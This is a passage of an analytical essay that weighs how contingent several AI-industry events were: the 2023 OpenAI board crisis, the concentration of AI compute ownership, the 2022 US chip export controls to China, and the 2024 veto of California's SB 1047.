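In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

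During those days the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of both companies. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", The Information reports. According to Marketing AI Institute, he said that the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles" and that Toner had suggested the merger, which she disputes. Both gave their accounts two years after a failed decision of their own, so messages from that week would be better evidence of what each person wanted.

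Altman's permanent removal came close to happening, because the board had already dismissed him. But he might have returned even if Sutskever had decided differently. If the company was about to collapse, the remaining directors would have faced the same pressure without Sutskever's signature. The merger was less likely. If the board had a 25% chance of holding firm, and a merger then had a 20% chance of going through, the chance of both was 5%.

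Probably neither change would have ended the race. Google, Anthropic and xAI were already competing, and Altman could have started another company and taken many of OpenAI's staff with him. OpenAI itself could more easily have turned out differently. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted against Altman, lost their board seats when he came back. If they had won, the board that considered turning OpenAI into a public benefit corporation in 2025 would have included people who had already shown they would overrule its chief executive.

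## Whether computing power had to be concentrated in a few firms

OpenAI took outside investment largely to pay for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A few American companies own most of the world's compute and rent part of it to OpenAI and its rivals. Compute might have ended up with a few owners even if those owners had been governments, Chinese companies, or different American companies, so separate tests are needed to judge whether ownership had to be concentrated, private, American, or in the hands of these particular companies.

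### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, measures the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents. In its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

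The simplest measure of concentration is the five largest owners' share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's figures for the other four. The table compares these with the amounts the leading laboratories used, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

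| Company | Owned at the end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Used by its own leading laboratory (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Oracle | Just over 1 | – |
| xAI | Most of what it used | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 |

The first five companies owned about 14.25 million of the 20 million, or 71%. Epoch AI reports the same share, up from 63% in early 2024. A shorter Epoch AI post gives about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the rise is better established than the exact share.

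The use of computing power was less concentrated than its ownership. The five laboratories in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch estimates were running by then. Google and Meta also use their chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents many to other companies. But the laboratories' share could grow quickly. In Epoch's illustration, two laboratories that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year would use about 80% within five years.

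Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are still buying computing power. They spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on these investments than their operations bring in.

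Companies did not always hold most AI computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 large AI machines. Companies' share of the machines' combined performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but the true private share may be even higher because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

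### Four claims about one outcome

We can state four outcomes for the end of 2025: five owners held more than half of the world's AI compute, private companies held more than half, more than half was in the United States, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in particular held more than half. An argument that concentration was inevitable doesn't show that Microsoft or Oracle had to be among the owners.

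### Why a few owners were likely

The usual structural argument starts from the observation that language models improve predictably with more training compute, so one training run on 100,000 chips should produce a better model than any of ten runs on 10,000. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The leading computers have also grown larger and more expensive. Summit, the US government computer that led in 2019, cost about $200 million in today's money, while xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, used about $7 billion of hardware.

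Training is also a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once however many people use the model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. Two companies with 50 million users each must recover $20 from every user, but a single company with 100 million users needs only $10 and can undercut them both. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. They expected much more competition among weaker models. In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they described fierce competition among the leaders but still thought that economies of scale could concentrate the market.

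The argument from economies of scale concerns companies that sell models, and it explains less about who owns the chips. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. That cost rises with the number of users, so a large company has less of an advantage in serving than in training. Training doesn't require owners as large as Google either. Colossus 1, which xAI now rents to Anthropic, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents would have been enough for about 67 such machines, each with a different owner. Economies of scale in training can explain why there aren't thousands of leading laboratories, but they don't explain why five companies own 71% of the chips.

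The firms' existing businesses explain more of the gap. Before demand for AI took off, Amazon, Microsoft and Google already ran the three largest cloud services, which rent computing to other companies. They had sites, engineers, customers and enough profit to pay for chips in advance. They also took less risk than a new company would, because they could use chips that no laboratory wanted to rent for their own products. Meta has no cloud business, but it could similarly use spare chips to choose what its users see.

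The supply of chips is even more concentrated than their ownership. Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone provided about half of the world's peak AI computing speed by mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's estimates. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and Google's, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Chipmakers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

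Dependence on Nvidia concentrates ownership only if chips are scarce and the largest buyers get them first, since a single supplier can otherwise sell to thousands of customers. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, which is some evidence of such concentration. But this would also be true if those customers wanted the most chips. Google, the largest owner, depends on Nvidia least, since its own chips provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

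A small number of large companies were therefore very likely to own much of the world's compute once AI became profitable. The structural argument is a weaker reason to expect that five of them would own 71% rather than, say, 50%.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and regulators had little opportunity to stop it. British merger rules at the time applied if the target had over £70 million in UK sales, or if the deal created or increased a share of at least a quarter of some market, and DeepMind had hardly any sales. A counterfactual in which regulators blocked the sale is therefore weak, because it would first require different merger rules. It is more realistic to imagine DeepMind's founders choosing another buyer, since Facebook was reportedly interested too.

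Neither alternative would have done much to spread compute. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, another of the same five companies would have owned the laboratory. Google would probably have had its chips anyway. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), its engineers trace the decision to build them to a 2013 forecast, made before Google bought DeepMind, that the company would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The purchase may have mattered a great deal to which laboratory used Google's compute, but that is a separate question from how concentrated compute was.

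### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 is a better candidate for a contingent choice. OpenAI needed a partner with money and data centres, and Amazon and Google had both. Microsoft could have put the money into its own research. An email from before the deal suggests that Microsoft was unlikely to do nothing. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far the company had fallen behind Google in machine learning. A US antitrust case against Google later made the email public. It shows that Microsoft had a strong motive to catch up, but not that investing in OpenAI was the only way to do so.

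If Microsoft had refused to invest in OpenAI and OpenAI had gone to Amazon or Google instead, the chips it used would have belonged to another of the five firms. If OpenAI had found no other investor, ChatGPT might have come later, and so might the rush to buy chips that followed, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Microsoft's investment may therefore have affected when companies bought so much computing power.

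Its effect on concentration was probably small. Without the chips Microsoft owned at the end of 2025, the other four companies would still hold 10.75 million of the remaining 16.5 million, or 65%. Removing Google's chips instead would leave the other four with 62%. These calculations unrealistically assume that everyone else's purchases stay the same, but rivals would more likely have bought some of the missing chips than given up their own.

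OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft, but it still relies just as heavily on large companies. It also rents computing power from Oracle and the newer cloud company CoreWeave, and has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, when OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their terms in April 2026, OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models.

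### Competition rulings

Competition authorities sometimes had an alternative. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying the British chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later. Regulators could also have blocked Nvidia's earlier purchase of Mellanox, whose equipment links thousands of chips into a single machine, but they allowed it.

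Nvidia lost the Arm case and still went on to dominate AI chips, which suggests limits to what such rulings could achieve. Without Mellanox, Nvidia might have faced stronger rivals, and chips might have been cheaper. Lower prices could have helped smaller buyers, but Google and Microsoft would also have paid less and could have bought more. Neither ruling concerned how much compute one company could own.

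Rulings on cloud companies were more relevant but came too late to affect how concentrated computing power was at the end of 2025. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it thought Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. Four months later it found problems with competition in cloud services and recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. Forcing cloud companies to separate from their AI laboratories might have changed who trained the leading models, but the cloud companies would still have owned the chips.

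### Public machines, then and now

The early lead of government computers is the best evidence that private ownership was not technically necessary. In 2019 the US Department of Energy owned the leading machines, Summit and Sierra, and used them for many kinds of science. Pilz and colleagues attribute the later shift to company ownership to a cycle of investment. Once it was clear from models like GPT-3 that AI could earn money, companies invested in larger machines, which produced better models and attracted more investment. From 2019 to 2025 the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public machines 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew about eightfold over the six years.

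Governments considered spending more on computing power, but on a much smaller scale than the largest firms. In January 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers access to compute. Congress did not approve the full sum, and the National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot a year later. The $2.6 billion would have bought little more than a third of Colossus, and the four largest spenders spent as much every 27 hours in the third quarter of 2026. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, opened its largest machine, JUPITER, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Colossus already had 200,000 six months earlier.

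To match the companies' 80% share in 2025, public owners would have needed more than five times the compute they had, and probably even more, because much private capacity is missing from the data. Fully funding the American proposal was a realistic alternative. It would have helped universities, but it would not have changed who owned most of the world's compute.

The US government could have afforded a much larger programme, including a machine the size of Colossus, whose hardware cost about 0.1% of what the government spends in a year. Owning such a machine might have let a public laboratory train a leading model. But it would have been a small part of the world's compute, and more ambitious proposals did not always involve public ownership. In November 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, but it wanted the government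 to give long contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Private ownership was therefore contingent only in the sense that governments could have chosen public ownership, which they were very unlikely to do.

### China and the American share

China provides a rough test of whether American institutions caused the concentration. Its government directs investment much more than the American government does, and its state-owned telecoms companies run large data centres. Yet four private companies, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, were expected to spend $102 billion in 2026, compared with $764 billion for five American companies, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Heffernan (2026), *United States vs China*. This supports the view that companies with large online businesses tend to buy the most compute, even under quite different governments.

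The evidence from China is only moderate support. Chinese companies were responding to the same American successes, so China is not an independent case. Epoch also puts all Chinese buyers in one category, so a Chinese five-firm share cannot be calculated from its figures.

The American share of AI computing power is large by every available count. The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI compute between 2022 and June 2026, and China 10%, according to Epoch figures in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and those they rent abroad, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access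 Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts at about a fifth of China's supply.

American restrictions on chip sales to China probably widened the gap, but they did not create the American majority. Pilz and colleagues put the United States at about 70% of performance at the start of 2019, more than three years before the main restrictions. Their estimate of China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15%, though they are unsure whether the rise was real. If it was, the size of the American lead was less secure than the 2019 and 2025 figures suggest. The American share of new compute was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

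Europe was an unlikely alternative by then. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, or about $60 billion a year. Amazon alone expected to spend more than three times that annual amount in 2026. A different result would probably have required European cloud companies to succeed in the 2000s, and no single decision would have made them succeed.

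### What xAI's late start adds

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, long after the five companies had built their data centres, and by March 2025 it had the world's most powerful known AI machine. A newcomer with enough money could therefore still catch up. This counts against the idea that the early owners had locked others out, and is good evidence that the list of leading owners was contingent.

xAI's example is poor evidence that ownership could have been widely spread. Few founders can raise $7 billion for one machine, and xAI bought its chips from Nvidia, as most of the others did. xAI then became part of SpaceX, a larger company that planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If SpaceX overtakes one of the five firms with the most computing power, the top five will have a new member,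 but their combined share may even rise.

Some of the five places were more secure than others. Google had its own chips, a cloud service and several products that needed AI before most of its rivals were buying on this scale, so it would probably have been among the largest owners after almost any of the decisions above. Oracle had just over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half a million more than xAI. OpenAI is one of Oracle's main customers, and if a few cloud contracts had gone differently, another company could have taken Oracle's place.

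## The US chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, so officials designed the controls before most people had used a modern language model. Historians can ask how close the government came to choosing another policy, and how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

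The rule applied only to chips that met two thresholds, as Kendler (2022) explained to exporters the following week in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. A chip had to perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Exporters could apply for a licence, but for most Chinese buyers officials would refuse by default. Under a provision called the foreign direct product rule, the thresholds also applied to chips that foreign companies made with American technology. The equipment controls covered Chinese factories able to make processors at 16 nanometres or below (smaller figures mean more advanced chips) and some kinds of memory. The new rule covered the whole of China, whereas the first Trump administration had restricted particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE.

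### How officials reached the decision

Several of the designers had argued for chip controls before they joined the government. Jason Matheny led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Tarun Chhabra and others wrote reports on limiting China's supply of chips and chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire led research at a congressional commission on AI that recommended export controls in 2021. Under President Biden, Matheny oversaw technology policy at the White House, and Chhabra ran a new technology directorate at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, several of whom described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls.

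Chivvis (2026), in a Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China strategy, writes that the team expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially with computing power. If so, a small early restriction would have a large effect later. A committee of cabinet-level officials approved the team's strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China.

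The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about their scope, which caused much of the delay until October. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments wanted strict controls, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more cautious. Treasury officials, the most vocal opponents, thought China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. Commerce was itself divided. Secretary Gina Raimondo shared much of the Treasury's view, but Alan Estevez, the former defence official she had chosen to run the export control bureau, supported the controls.

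Two events in the summer of 2022 made the NSC team want to move quickly. Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100 chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. One official told Chivvis that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

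On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales will restrict China's* that up to $400 million of Nvidia's sales were at risk. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. They rarely did so, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. The October rule used the same two measures, so officials had probably settled its basic design six weeks earlier.

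Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the new aim on 16 September. Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*).

Officials had a plan by late 2021, so the Taiwan crisis did not cause the controls, though it may have determined the month they were issued. However, most of the evidence about 2021 comes from interviews that officials gave years later, often anonymously, when many of them were defending the policy against President Trump's changes. The strategy paper and the first plan would be much better evidence of how open the decision was.

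### Which alternatives were realistic

**Controlling equipment but not AI chips.** This alternative requires the smallest change. During the transition to Biden's presidency, the team was told to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and the ban on AI chips extended that plan. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that a complete end to AI chip sales was one of the biggest surprises of the rule. Since Treasury officials objected to cutting off high-end chips, Biden could have approved the equipment controls and postponed the rest.

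Biden leaned toward the tougher side, though. He told his staff to keep the controls narrow, but he also told them to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China. Chivvis reports that Biden thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Controlling only equipment was a realistic choice, but probably not the most likely one.

**Banning sales only to the Chinese military.** ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that the government was right to stop military sales but should have left the rest of the Chinese market open. Sullivan objected on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that nobody could enforce the distinction. Officials had also seen suppliers avoid the Trump administration's first restrictions on sales to Huawei,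 in 2019, by shipping goods from outside the United States. The people in charge therefore already doubted that a ban limited to military buyers would work, although it was easy to propose.

One possible alternative was to wait for the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the chipmaking equipment that China needs. American officials had been negotiating with both for months, and Kendler acknowledged that controls work better when several countries adopt them. Estevez said in October 2022, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it." His remark is good evidence that waiting was a real option, because he made it before anyone knew how the allies would respond. The talks then sped up, and by the end of January 2023 both countries had agreed to follow. Waiting might have delayed the controls by only a few months, but the delay could have been much longer, because the American move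 was meant to show the allies that the United States would bear some of the cost.

The old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead was existing policy, so it would have continued if nobody had acted. But by the summer of 2021 the committee had approved a paper that favored a different approach. The team's technical reason was that a developer could combine many older chips to match the computing power of fewer new ones. A two-generation lead might be enough to keep an advantage in radar, but it does much less to limit the size of an AI training run. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra added that the old aim became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival.

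### Pressure for controls and the people who designed them

Some tightening was very likely no matter who worked at the NSC. The first Trump administration had restricted Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and had pressed the Netherlands to stop sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez called this "a continuity of action" with Biden's policy. The Pentagon feared that China's armed forces were catching up. GZERO Media's *Biden has one week left. His chip war with China isn't done* cites "clear, bipartisan support" for export controls in Washington.

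But much of the evidence of that support dates from after October 2022. Members of Congress who welcomed the rule and asked for more were responding to a policy that already existed. As with the Senate's vote on Iraq, their support doesn't show that they would have put the policy on the agenda themselves.

The case for contingency is that a few people connected three facts early: AI improves with more compute, China depended on foreign chips, and a legal tool could reach foreign factories. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language model development was a big focus in 2022, but that officials found the controls easier to explain by pointing to nuclear modelling and weapons design. He now works for Anthropic, which supports chip controls, and he has an obvious reason to claim foresight.

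Sullivan's account differs slightly. He recalls that AI demonstrations impressed him early in his time in office, but he describes the original motive more broadly, as denying a rival an input to military power. He says generative AI then changed his team's view of what to control. The public documents of 2022 fit either account. Kendler's presentation covered AI for military planning and electronic warfare, and in his September speech Sullivan gave biotechnology and clean energy the same priority as computing.

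Without this group, someone else would probably have proposed the ban once ChatGPT made AI a leading political issue. The commission's report was already public, and the legal tool existed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nationwide ban on AI chip sales by the end of 2022 was 80% with the group in office and 15% without it. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 15/80, or 81%. If the chances by the end of 2024 were 95% and 60%, it falls to 37%. On these guesses, the group was probably necessary for a ban by the end of 2022, but probably not for one by the end of 2024.

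The 60% may overstate how strong the backup was, because a ban was becoming politically harder to impose. The 2022 rule surprised Nvidia. A year or two later, the company would have had far larger sales to defend and more influence in Washington.

### What the later changes show

The controls changed several times after 2022, as described in The Wire China's articles and Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

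| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Commerce banned the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had modified to stay within the first limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Commerce restricted high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The "diffusion rule" created three tiers of access to AI chips for countries worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The new Trump administration announced that it had withdrawn the diffusion rule | Looser |
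| By August 2025 | The administration banned Nvidia's H20, then allowed sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025 | Trump said he would approve sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |

The exact limit was still in dispute when the controls were changed in 2023. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, and one person involved told The Wire China that the White House and three other departments rejected this. This is the best-documented clash between Commerce and the White House over scope, but it happened a year after the original decision and after ChatGPT's release, so it is only indirect evidence of what Commerce would have accepted in 2022.

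The reversals of 2025 resemble the test of putting a different person in the same office. They show that a president who cared more about trade could loosen the controls even though both parties supported them. Trump allowed sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, which undermines the claim that no American government would sell advanced chips to China. His decision returned policy to something close to the old aim of staying a little ahead.

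But Trump faced different pressures in 2025 than Biden had in 2022. China had cut off supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers needed, and Trump wanted concessions in trade talks. Nvidia had become a $4 trillion company whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, could appeal to Trump directly. The administration had also closed the NSC directorate that designed the controls. A different choice under these pressures is weak evidence of whether Biden, with his own advisers and aims, might have chosen differently three years earlier.

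The reversals were also partial. Trump's government kept the newest chips out of China, and its AI plan of July 2025 recommended further controls on parts for chipmaking equipment. Estevez says that even the diffusion rule is still on the books, and that the government only announced it would not enforce it. So two very different administrations kept some controls but set the limit in different places. This fits the view that some restriction was hard to avoid and that its extent depended on who was in office.

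### Chinese AI without the controls

To estimate the effect, we can suppose that Biden had issued no nationwide rule in 2022 and that the measures against Huawei had stayed in place. Chinese companies could then have bought H100s as soon as Nvidia shipped them. This would have changed less in the first year than it might seem, because even under the actual rule they could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023.

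Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the effect over a longer period. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%. If the total had stayed the same and China had kept its 21%, Nvidia would have sold about 60% more there in 2024. This estimate may be too high, because American demand soared after ChatGPT's release and would have reduced China's share anyway. It may also be too low, because Chinese companies might have ordered far more if they could have bought the best chips. The figures also exclude smuggled chips.

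Other evidence suggests that the controls limited China's access to compute. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make anything as good for two years. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put China's output of advanced chips that year at about 200,000, far below its demand. Estevez says that Chinese companies themselves name access to high-end compute as their biggest shortfall. He adds that they have to link weaker chips in more complicated systems, which cost more and use more power.

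The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much narrower than the gap in chips. In a 2026 interview with Estevez, The Wire China suggested that Chinese companies were level with American ones by some measures and had perhaps fallen back recently, but were not years behind. Estevez replied that officials had never expected a huge gap. He said this in hindsight, though, and Sullivan's stated aim in 2022 was the largest possible lead.

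A small gap doesn't show that the controls failed, because it could have been smaller still without them. Chhabra thinks the race would be much tighter if China, which already has the engineers and the electricity, also had the chips. The claim that more chips would help China is well supported, since extra compute allows larger training runs and more users, but how much they would help is uncertain. Chinese companies have built strong models with a small share of the world's compute, so skill and efficient methods can make up for some of the shortage. They have also rented chips abroad, which Estevez considers a riskier weakness in the controls than smuggling.

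### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls helped the industry they were supposed to hold back. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the restrictions on AI chips are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well beyond the limit the equipment controls were meant to enforce. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC made the processor without the most advanced machines by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures.

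Estevez replies that China announced its drive for self-sufficiency in 2015 and would have pursued it whatever Washington did. Chhabra says the decisive shock came from the measures against ZTE and Huawei, after which Chinese leaders could no longer rely on American technology. If they are right, the 2022 rule added little to China's existing determination to become self-sufficient.

This answers only part of the criticism. A government may want domestic chips for years while its companies keep buying better foreign ones. The ban on Nvidia's best products gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and those orders brought Huawei money and experience. But the equipment controls made advanced chips harder to produce in China. SMIC's phone processor shows that Chinese engineers could get around some of the limits, but not that they produced such a chip sooner than they would have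 with unrestricted equipment.

The two halves of the rule should therefore be judged separately. If Biden had restricted only equipment, Chinese companies would have had more compute and less reason to buy Chinese chips, while Chinese chipmakers would have faced the same obstacles. That might have delayed a domestic rival to Nvidia, as Treasury officials hoped, while allowing stronger Chinese models in the meantime. Whether that would have been better for the United States depends largely on how soon AI becomes decisive for national power. Brookings's case for selling the H200 relied on the claim that AI progress had levelled off, which the models of 2026 do not support.

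The answer also depends on the end date. Estevez regards the controls as temporary, since they lose their purpose once China can make equally good chips. The speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that China would make anything dramatically better than the H200 within ten years. If Nvidia sells large numbers of H200s to China in the meantime, it will be much harder to tell how long the original controls would have held Chinese AI back.

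## The veto of California's SB 1047

The fate of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, depended in the end on Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower law, SB 53. To judge how contingent the veto was, a historian has to find out whether Newsom could realistically have signed the first bill and which of its provisions were never revived.

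### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The bill required developers, before training such a model, to be able to shut it down completely, and to write a safety plan and publish a version of it. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

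The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused injury or damage, or put the public in immediate danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that, after advice from AI companies and researchers, Wiener had already cut back the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe occurred.

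*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills* notes that they rarely do. An override would have needed 54 of the Assembly's 80 votes, six more than the bill had received, so the decision was effectively Newsom's.

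### Whether Newsom could have signed

We can infer little about Newsom himself from the legislature's wide majorities. He vetoed 18% of the bills he received that season, so most became law, but few of those faced as much opposition as SB 1047.

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. So did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and Zoe Lofgren, who wanted the federal government to handle the issue. Elon Musk and more than a hundred Hollywood figures supported it, as did Californians, by 62% to 25%, in a poll whose wording one of the bill's critics had helped to write. Anthropic's position is less clear. Friedland (2024), in a newsletter from Georgetown's CSET, counts it as a supporter, but Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, says its letter to Newsom neither supported nor opposed the final text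 outright.

Newsom had close ties to the technology industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that Google's founders were on the guest list for his wedding, and that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to help him survive a recall vote. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, adds that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired one of his confidants as a lobbyist. In 2023, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless vehicles, and he vetoed a second version the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

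These ties did not settle every decision. In the same year, Newsom signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, although trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed it. The driverless truck bill is a closer comparison. Newsom was willing to bargain over it and offered its sponsors several amendments, which they did not accept. In contrast, Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with him at all while SB 1047 was going through the legislature. If Newsom had wanted to sign some version of the bill, his staff would probably have asked for changes, so the lack of engagement is moderate evidence that he was not looking for a way to approve it.

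A prediction market gives a rough idea of what outsiders believed. The blogger thezvi reports in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the chance of Newsom signing the bill implied by Polymarket's price fell from 46% to 20% on 17 September, when he spoke publicly about its possible "chilling effect". Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, thought the veto was obvious from then on. The Hill wrote that the veto followed "weeks of skepticism" about what Newsom would do.

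The 20% combines two kinds of uncertainty, because traders did not know whether Newsom had made up his mind. It would fit a 60% chance that he had already decided on a veto and a 40% chance that he was still undecided and equally likely to sign or veto the bill.

### What Newsom's own words are worth

Days before the veto, Newsom said the decision on bills like this one depends on "who the last person on the call was". Taken literally, this would make the veto highly contingent, since a different last caller could have changed the decision.

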